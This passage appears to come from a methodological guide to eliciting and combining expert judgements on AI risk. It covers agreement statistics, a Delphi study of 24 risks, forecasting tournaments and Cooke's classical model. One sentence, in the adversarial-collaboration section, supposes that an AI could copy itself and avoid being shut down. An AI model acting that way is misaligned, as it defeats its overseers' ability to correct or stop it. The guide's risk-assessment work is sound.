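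| Previous items | Random order for each rater | Raters lose the easy start, and a live panel can't discuss one item together |
| Answer format | Random groups get different formats, with separate results for each | A larger sample, and two headline numbers to explain |
| Group average | Private estimates first, then everyone's reasons along with the numbers | More writing and a slower exercise |
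| The rater's own best guess | Ask for the lowest and highest values first | Three answers instead of one |

None of these measures is completely reliable. A rater who gives an estimate before seeing the baseline may stick to it out of pride. Limits can also become anchors if a rater writes 10% and 50% and then just picks the middle. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* found that asking language models for several estimates does not reliably remove bias from their judgments.

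Comparing random groups works well in a survey of thousands but badly in a panel of ten. If the experts' answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of five will typically be off by about 6 points through chance, so only an effect of 12 points or more would stand out. The malware pilot, which presented its puzzles in rising order of difficulty, had the same problem. Murray and colleagues could have given one group the hardest puzzle first, but with only two groups, they could not have told whether a difference came from the order or from the people.

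When a panel is small, the organiser can test the wording on a larger, cheaper group by giving two versions of the question to a few hundred people with some knowledge of the field, such as graduate students. If the answers barely differ, the panel can use either version, although specialists may still react differently from students. If the answers differ a lot, each panellist should answer both versions, a week or more apart, and then explain any contradiction.

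## Measuring and explaining disagreement among raters

Most panels still disagree after their last round. The organiser then has to describe the disagreement accurately and find its cause, because the right response depends on the cause. If raters misread a question, it needs new wording and another round, but more rounds will not settle a dispute about values.

### Measures of agreement

A common measure of disagreement about probabilities and quantities is the interquartile range, the distance between the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers. Suppose eight raters put the chance of some harm at 2%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 60%. The middle half lies between 4.5% and 9%, so the interquartile range is 4.5 points. If the last rater had said 12% instead of 60%, the interquartile range would be the same, but the standard deviation, which uses every answer, would fall from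 about 19 points to about 3. Readers can't learn from either number that seven raters roughly agree and one sees a much greater danger, so a small panel should publish all its answers.

Measuring disagreement in percentage points also works badly for rare events. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% are less than one point apart but differ by a factor of ten, which may matter a great deal to whoever pays for protection.

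For yes-or-no ratings, Baret and colleagues counted the items on which more than half, or more than two-thirds, of the OECD's experts gave the same answer. A majority is easy to understand, but a simple majority rule treats a 6-to-5 vote the same as an 11-to-0 vote. If experts rate on a confidence scale, the organiser must also choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, ratings of 49% and 51% count as disagreement, while ratings of 51% and 100% count as agreement.

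Two raters who answer at random will also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The correction for chance can give odd results when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose that two raters judge whether an AI system can do each of ten tasks. Both say "yes" to eight tasks, and each says "yes" to a different one of the other two, so they agree on 80% of the tasks and each says "yes" 90% of the time. By chance, both would say "yes" to a task 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "no" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about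 −0.11.

Another pair might also agree on eight of ten tasks, but with each rater saying "yes" five times. Their expected agreement is 50% and their kappa is 0.6. The difference in kappa is reasonable because, when almost every answer is "yes", agreement is weak evidence that the raters can tell easy tasks from hard ones, and the first pair never agreed on which task was too hard. But a reader who sees only −0.11 will probably think the raters almost always disagreed. Reporting agreement on each answer separately is clearer. In the first pair, 16 of the 18 "yes" answers matched, and neither of the two "no" answers did.

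Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is more flexible because it works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. Lopsided answers are still a problem, though, since alpha for the first pair is about −0.06.

Baret and colleagues report that kappa generally showed low agreement in the OECD's studies. The low kappa in literacy may be partly due to lopsided answers, since the experts thought that AI could answer most of the questions. An organiser who publishes kappa or alpha should therefore also publish the raw percentage of agreement and the share of each answer.

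### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The rule for declaring consensus can matter as much as the choice of statistic. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds of online questionnaires in September, October and November 2025. From the second round on, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers and each other's anonymous comments. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

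For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity to show how much harm they expected by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations would continue as before, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" new efforts. The rubric described every level in ten areas of harm. Three of them were:

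| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under USD 10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | USD 10,000 to 1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | USD 1 million to 100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | USD 100 million to 10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
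| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | USD 100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

These are the five risks with the highest average severity, with the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
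| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The severity scores lie within 0.05 points of each other, so the order of the five means little. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five did, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

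The panel agreed much less about priorities. Each expert chose three of the 24 risks as the most worrying. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, while random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but only 20th for severity, perhaps because all the experts chose from the full list while only self-declared specialists rated severity.

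### What counted as consensus

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. They generally considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsible. Saeri and colleagues declared consensus on a rating when at least 90% of the answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (Their supplement gives the second figure as 50%.)

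By this rule, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the actor-risk combinations with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be true, but a five-point scale would produce a similar pattern even if the experts disagreed equally about everyone.

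Suppose opinions about two actors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point, one centred on 3 and the other on 5, and each expert picks the nearest available level. Experts who would like to answer 6 have to answer 5. For the actor at 5, about 69% of the panel answers 5 and 93% answers 4 or 5, so the panel reaches consensus. For the actor at 3, only 38% answers 3 and 87% answers 2, 3 or 4, so the panel misses both targets. An organiser who wants to compare agreement in the middle of a scale with agreement at its ends should test the consensus rule on invented data like these before collecting real answers.

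### What the 10% figure shows

Saeri and colleagues didn't apply a consensus rule to the severity ratings because they considered such rules unsuitable for probability distributions. The finding about 18 of the 24 risks is therefore based on averages. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and in such cases an average can be far from the typical answer. If eight of ten raters say 2% and two say 50%, the average is 11.6%, which is above the 10% threshold. The data are public, so readers can check whether the medians also exceed 10%.

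The result also depends on where the rubric puts the thresholds. In a pilot with six experts, the catastrophic level began at USD 10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to USD 100 billion because some risks already cause more than USD 10 billion of damage a year and would almost certainly have counted as catastrophic. The change left a gap in the rubric, so a loss of USD 50 billion has no level.

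The columns don't match each other well either. "Widespread misinformation campaigns" are a minor harm under democratic norms, but "nationwide disinformation" is a severe one under toxic content, so an expert could reasonably rate the same campaign 2 or 4. One panellist asked whether to count all the harm AI causes or only the difference from a world without AI. The panellist's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The number of deaths to blame on the formula depends on whether it is compared with a better test or with no test.

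Saeri and colleagues compare their Delphi results with forecasting tournaments, which gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 (0.01–0.35%). But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. That is about 800 million people, 800 times the number in the Delphi rubric. The Delphi rubric also counted a loss of USD 100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, while the tournament had no financial threshold. The same person could consistently give 15% to the Delphi question and 0.1% to the tournament's.

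The best reading of the Delphi result is that, for each of 18 risks, these experts on average see at least a 10% chance of USD 100 billion of damage or something they consider comparable. This is still a serious finding, but a headline about a 10% chance of catastrophe will make most readers think of something much worse. Readers also can't add the 18 figures together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, that overall chance would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same event. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this probability, and their categories overlap, since an AI model that helps to make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

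### An item that raters could not interpret alike

One of the 24 risks was "AI welfare and rights", the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally. None of the rubric's ten areas covered harm to an AI system. The experts were instructed to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which they found difficult.

The raters' comments on AI welfare show that they were rating different things. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was no harm, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming. Another thought current systems were very unlikely to have welfare, and rated the harm that people would do to themselves by believing otherwise. An average of these answers has no clear meaning. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and warned against reading its low ratings as a judgement that the issue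 is unimportant. However, the item is still included in the statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The organisers found this problem by reading the comments, and no agreement statistic would have revealed it. If every expert had given the item a 1, kappa would not have distinguished those who did so because they thought AI could not suffer from those who did so because the rubric had no place for suffering.

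### Four causes of disagreement

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disputed points into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Disagreements among raters fall into similar groups.

Raters can disagree because they read the question differently. The OECD's numeracy panel split because some experts imagined many narrow systems and others one general system. Raters can also differ over how to treat ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a die that is known to have a star on one side and may have one on each of three others. Someone asked how confident to be that a star will come up might say 1/6, counting only the known star, while someone asked whether a star could come up might say 4/6, counting the possible ones too.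 Raters of AI risk must likewise decide whether to count only the routes to disaster that they know are real, or also those that nobody has ruled out. To detect such differences, the organiser can ask each rater to restate the question and describe one outcome that would just barely count as a "yes".

Raters sometimes disagree because they know different things. A language specialist may not know what vision systems can do, as Baret and colleagues found. Such disagreements tend to shrink when people exchange references. In the Delphi study, one panellist first rated education as minimally vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents. After reading other experts' comments, the panellist changed the rating to highly vulnerable, citing the number of schools that use AI for tutoring and grading and the sensitivity of student records. A written reason that names a fact other raters lacked is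 good evidence that the disagreement came from a difference in knowledge.

Raters can disagree about whether tests reflect the real world. The two groups in the malware pilot had the same test results but disagreed about how well solving puzzles predicts success in real attacks. They needed evidence connecting the tests to real attacks, such as an uplift study, rather than more results of the same kind.

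Raters can disagree because their worldviews and values differ. Those who expect the world to change slowly will read the same evidence differently from those who expect sudden breaks. Values matter most when the question asks what someone should do. One Delphi panellist compared AI to a knife, arguing that a user who commits a crime is more responsible than the manufacturer. Another compared it to social media and put most of the responsibility on the companies. Saeri and colleagues call disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical and disagreement about responsibility largely normative, so better data might settle much of the disagreement about vulnerability but little of that about responsibility.

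### Asking what would change a rater's mind

Written reasons often show the cause of a disagreement, but people don't always know why they believe something, so conditional questions are a useful check. The organiser describes a possible piece of evidence and asks each rater how likely it is to turn up, what they would estimate if it did, and what they would estimate if it didn't.

Consider an invented uplift study that tests whether a model helps volunteers to complete a simulated attack. Four raters estimate how likely a criminal group with the model is to succeed in a real one:

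| Rater | Estimate now | Chance that the study finds a benefit | Estimate if it does | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| B | 35% | 20% | 55% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| D | 35% | 50% | 36% | 34% |

A and B are 15 points apart only because they expect different results from the study. They will agree once it is done, whatever it finds, so it is worth paying for. C and D are also 15 points apart, but they expect the same result. The gap between them will grow to 24 points if the study finds a benefit and shrink to 6 if it doesn't. D thinks simulated attacks are almost useless for judging real ones, so the organiser should ask D what kind of evidence would be more useful.

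To be consistent, each rater's current estimate should also equal the average of their two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each result is. For A, that is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%. Raters often get this wrong at first, and correcting it makes them think about what they really expect.

A forecasting question can't help explain why raters disagree about a risk if the answer wouldn't change anyone's estimate of that risk. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a forecaster, Eve, who sees a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. If the attack happened, Eve's estimate of a catastrophe would still be 3%, so finding out whether it happens would tell Eve nothing about the larger risk.

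### The tournament that did not converge

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion could bring the forecasts of experts and superforecasters closer. The 169 participants explained their forecasts to each other and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) report that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

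Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be proven wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. But a belief that AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability could also explain why their forecasts were extreme only for the long run.

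The format probably didn't help resolve the disagreement. The participants discussed 59 questions, mostly in written comments, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant thought the discussion stopped being productive after a couple of weeks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project that gave people more time to consider a single question, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about it. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They read background material, held video calls and searched for "cruxes", questions whose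 answers would change their minds about the chance of such a catastrophe.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. The institute tested four explanations for the gap.

The institute found moderate evidence against poor engagement or misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement, since participants put in many hours and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of the institute's summary objected that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

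Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to one of its top cruxes to close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants, or 5%. Economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

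Different expectations for the long run explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed, which leads to a more than hundredfold difference in the groups' answers when a question has a deadline of 2100.

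*Different worldviews.* The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be similarly dangerous to humans. They also put more trust in arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. Readers of the summary questioned whether this is a general difference in outlook. Anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory because there are no past cases to cite, so the difference in method may be a result of the disagreement, not its cause. Asking both groups to judge a long argument on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations.

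One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants evidently treated their colleagues' views as evidence. This is often sensible, but it can lead a group to hold its position partly because each member is waiting for others to change their minds first.

The project shows that 22 well-informed people can work on a question for weeks, understand each other fairly well, and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A third or fourth Delphi round is therefore unlikely to resolve a similar dispute. The project doesn't show how divided experts are in general, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly and found the concerned group through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

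### When to report two camps

Baret and colleagues recommend giving decision makers a single summary estimate, or perhaps two or three if there are distinct schools of thought. In the 2023 project, the average of the final medians is about 10%, which is more than 80 times the typical sceptic's estimate and half the typical concerned participant's, so a reader who saw only that figure would not know that it represents neither group's view.

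Two camps are worth reporting when the answers form two clusters with few in between, the split remains after the organiser has clarified the wording and shared the evidence, and the raters in each cluster give similar reasons. Sorting raters by their answers alone doesn't show that there are two camps, because any panel can be divided into a more worried half and a less worried half. A better test is to group raters by something else, such as whether they think tests reflect real attacks, and then check whether the groups' estimates differ.

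The organiser should usually report a single unusual answer as a minority view, with its reasons. If the dispute is about values, the organiser should say so and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it.

For each camp, the report should give its size, range of estimates, main argument and the evidence that would change its mind. Size can mislead because it depends on whom the organiser recruits. The institute chose to recruit 11 people for each side of the 2023 project, and a panel that splits 8 to 4 may only show whom the organiser knew. Track records don't yet settle which camp to trust on AI. When the first 38 tournament questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between people's accuracy on them and their views of long-term risk.

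Two groups of raters who disagree about a risk may still favour the same decision. If a company will release a model only when the chance of some harm is below 1%, estimates of 5% and 40% both rule out release, and the organiser can say so before describing the dispute. In the tournament, the experts and superforecasters who disagreed so much about extinction from AI also had to divide an extra USD 10,000 among efforts to reduce different threats to humanity. Both groups gave the largest share to reducing the threat from AI.

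## Combining the ratings into one result

Even when a panel has split into two camps, its ratings often have to be combined into a single number. A risk model takes one value for each probability, and a company that has set a limit on some risk needs a figure to compare with it. The organiser can treat all raters alike or give some more weight than others, and this choice can make the result several times larger or smaller. The organiser should choose the rule before the answers arrive, because someone who has seen them can pick whichever rule gives the result they prefer.

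### Simple rules for probabilities

The mean adds up the answers and divides by their number. The median is the middle answer, or the point halfway between the two middle ones. A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme answers, for example the highest and the lowest, and averages the rest. The geometric mean of odds takes three steps:

1. Turn each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A probability of 60% becomes odds of 1.5.
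2. Multiply the odds of all *n* raters together and take the *n*th root.
3. Turn the result *o* back into a probability, *o* ÷ (1 + *o*).

The table applies these rules to the five final answers for the malware pilot's fourth puzzle and to the eight invented ratings, including one outlier, from the discussion of disagreement.

| Rule | Pilot: 60, 55, 60, 33, 33% | Invented: 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 60% |
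|---|---|---|
| Mean | 48.2% | 12.5% |
| Median | 55% | 5.5% |
| Trimmed mean, without highest and lowest | 49.3% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 48.0% | 7.6% |

Group A averaged 58% in the pilot and group B 33%, so none of the four results describes either group. The median is close to group A's view only because three of the five panelists were in group A. If one of those three had shared group B's view, the median would have fallen to 33%, but the mean only to about 43%. The median is therefore a poor choice for a panel with two groups of similar size.

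In the pilot, most of the rules give similar results because the answers are near the middle of the scale. For rare harms, the rules can give very different results. In the 2023 project on existential risk from AI, the mean of the two groups' medians (0.12% and 20%) is about 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

The right rule for combining ratings depends on how the result will be used. Suppose that one of the eight invented raters is right and nobody knows which. The chance of harm is then the mean, 12.5%, and this is the figure to use when calculating expected damage. The single answer of 60% contributes 7.5 of those 12.5 points. This is reasonable if that rater may have seen a real danger, but not if the rater misread the question.

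The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently than the ordinary mean. Suppose two raters say 10% and 50%, and then a study appears that should double everyone's odds. Their answers become 18% and 67%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 40%. Combining the original answers first (25%) and then doubling the odds also gives 40%. With the ordinary mean, updating first gives 42% and combining first gives 46%. This consistency makes the geometric mean attractive when raters have the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it.

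Very low answers can dominate the geometric mean of odds. If the rater who said 2% had said 0.01%, it would have fallen from 7.6% to 4.1%, while the ordinary mean would barely have moved. A single answer of 0% makes the whole result 0%, whatever the other raters answer. An organiser who plans to use this method should therefore ask raters for a number above zero.

A trimmed mean drops the most extreme ratings, which protects the result from an expert who misread the question but can also discard the rating of the only expert who sees a danger. On a panel of eight, the organiser can ask the outlier to explain their rating. For most AI panels, the best plan is to put the mean into the risk model, use the median to describe typical opinion, and publish both when they differ a lot.

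### Pushing the average away from 50%

If several people have independent reasons to think that something is likely, their average can be too cautious. Extremising corrects this by pushing the combined probability away from 50%. The usual formula raises the combined odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

new odds = (combined odds)^*a*

Suppose three raters each start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The average is 70%, but someone who knew all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds (2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 12.7) and arrive at 93%, so the right value of *a* here is 3. If all three had read the same report, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 70% would be correct.

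Extremising therefore suits raters who have worked separately and know different things. It is much less suitable for panels that have just shared their evidence, since the revised estimates already include what the others knew. Choosing *a* is also difficult because real raters share some evidence, and estimating how much requires past questions with known answers, which AI panels rarely have.

The malware pilot shows another problem. Setting *a* = 2 lowers the mean from 48.2% to 46.4%, because the mean is slightly below 50%. Yet every expert thought the model would raise the criminals' chance of success above the 25% they had without it. It would make more sense to push the mean away from that baseline, by squaring the factor by which the experts had raised the odds. That gives 72%, which is higher than any expert's answer. Neither adjustment is justified here, because the pilot's experts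 had the same baseline and the same description of the puzzle.

### Averaging ranges

Questions about quantities, such as the number of attacks per year, produce a range or a distribution from each rater. Averaging all the low ends and then all the high ends is a simple way to combine ranges, but it can produce a range that every rater thinks is wrong. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts who are each 90% sure of their ranges, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range, although both experts are at least 90% sure that the truth lies outside it.

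Averaging the probabilities avoids this. The organiser picks a value, averages the raters' probabilities that the true value is below it, and repeats this for many values. In the example, the combined 90% range runs from just above 0 to just below 11, which correctly reflects that the panel does not know which expert is right. The combined median is the value at which the averaged probability reaches 50%.

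The difference also affects best guesses. In an elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. A few very high answers raise an average of medians but have little effect on the median of a combined distribution.

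Across 570 predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights. Organisers who use the four-part question from the IDEA protocol often average the lowest values and the highest values separately. They could instead turn each rater's answers into a simple distribution and average the distributions, which could reduce the error without asking raters any more questions.

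Adding raters may not help if some of them are wildly wrong. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed (enormous errors are fairly common), and uses simulations to show that averages of these forecasts may never converge. One rater can shift a mean of probabilities only by a limited amount, because a probability can't exceed 100%, but dollar estimates of damage have no upper limit, so averaging experts' best guesses is a risky way to estimate damage in a risk model.

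### Cooke's classical model

Everything so far treats all raters alike. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions. It works as follows:

1. The organiser writes seed questions, usually 10 to 15, about quantities in the experts' field that the organiser can check but the experts don't know.
2. For each seed question and each real question, the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
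3. The organiser gives each expert a calibration score and an information score from the seed questions.
4. The organiser multiplies the two scores, sets the result to zero for experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1.
5. The organiser averages the experts' distributions for the real questions, using these weights.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how far the results depart from this:

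*T* = 2*N* × sum over the bands of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in a band and *p* is the expected share. An empty band adds nothing to *T*. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The organiser looks it up in the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

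Take two experts who have each answered ten seed questions:

| Band | Expected share | Expert with good ranges: hits | Adds to the sum | Overconfident expert: hits | Adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| 5% to 50% value | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| 50% to 95% value | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
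| Sum | | | 0.044 | | 0.751 |
| *T* (20 × sum) | | | 0.89 | | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.002 |

If an expert is calibrated, about one true value in ten should fall outside the range between their 5% and 95% values. Two out of ten could easily happen by chance, but six out of ten would happen very rarely.

An expert could easily get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each seed question, the organiser takes the smallest interval that contains the truth and every expert's values, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score for that question is:

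information = sum over the bands of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *r*)

where *r* is the share of the interval that the band takes up. The expert's information score is the average over all seed questions. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

The example also includes a cautious expert whose ranges always contained the true value, which fell five times in each of the two middle bands. For simplicity, each expert's ranges are equally wide on every question.

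| Expert | Typical answer | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranges | 30, 50, 70 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 78% |
| Cautious | 20, 50, 80 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 21% |
| Overconfident | 40, 50, 60 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | Under 1% |

The overconfident expert has by far the best information score but almost no influence. This is typical of the method, because calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, whereas information scores differ much less. Experts get the most weight in the long run by stating what they believe, so the scoring gives them no reason to widen or narrow their ranges.

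The cut-off could be a conventional 0.05, which would exclude only the overconfident expert. Cooke's standard procedure instead tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off with the best score. This procedure, known as optimising the weights, often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight.

The calibration score can be used to separate terrible ranges from decent ones, but not to rank the decent ones. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1, so two equally good experts could score 0.9 and 0.1 by luck alone, and the first would get nine times the weight of the second.

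The three-value format also doesn't suit the chance of a single event. For these probabilities, the classical model has experts sort events into bins, such as 10–20%, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues explain in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. The organiser then checks whether events in each bin happen about as often as the bin predicts, which takes many events per bin. It is easier to turn the probability into a quantity, for instance by asking how many of 100 criminal groups would succeed.

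### Do performance weights help?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the calibration scores in 45 published studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. Most panels still have at least one or two experts who score 0.05 or higher, and the case for weighting is that seed questions can be used to identify them.

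*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 76 of 78 studies when researchers scored both methods on the seed questions that had set the weights. This is weak evidence, since the weights had been chosen to do well on those questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that an earlier comparison of 45 cases measured success by multiplying calibration by information, the same formula that sets the weights.

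Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi ran a fairer test on 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combinations on the rest, repeating this for every possible way of dividing the questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would happen about twice in ten million tries. On average, the combined score for performance weights was 1.63 times as high.

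This advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. The average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower for performance weights (0.43) than for equal weights (0.54). The gain was largest in studies with a very good best expert. The advantage also depends on the classical model's own measure of success, so a user who cares more about calibration than about narrow ranges might prefer equal weights.

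A more neutral measure is the distance between the median and the truth, and the typical error of averaged medians was 1.65 times that of the best performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times that of equally weighted ones. (Cooke and colleagues call the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but a fall from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction.) Equal weights therefore made the error only about 13% larger than performance weights did (1.65/1.46). Even this gap probably overstates the advantage of performance weights, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Most of the improvement comes from averaging distributions instead of medians, and this requires no seed questions.

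The weights can also be unstable. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When the weights were calculated from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, eight experts got some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general, but not the particular weights in any one study.

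The newest evidence comes from Calleo's simulations, in which eight artificial experts answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. Performance weights without an optimised cut-off reduced the error on the new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights. Optimised weights ranged from 6% better to 1% worse. These results depend on how realistic the assumptions behind the artificial experts are, but an organiser who wants performance weights should probably skip the optimisation, even though it is standard practice.

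### The dispute with Bolger and Rowe

In *There is Data, and then there is Data*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) continue an argument that began with their claim that giving experts unequal weights is unlikely to bring any significant benefit. They think it is too hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise for calculating the weights. If the measure is poor, the weights are mostly noise, and a simple average does about as well with much less work.

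In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke replied that Bolger and Rowe had ignored a large public collection of data on how real experts perform. They answered that only experiments can settle the matter. They have a point, since nobody has randomly assigned panels to one method or the other and waited for the answers to the real questions. All of the studies above use seed questions in place of those answers.

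Cooke and colleagues later tested whether differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of the panel's answers. If no expert were consistently better than the others, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas only two or three such studies would be expected by chance.

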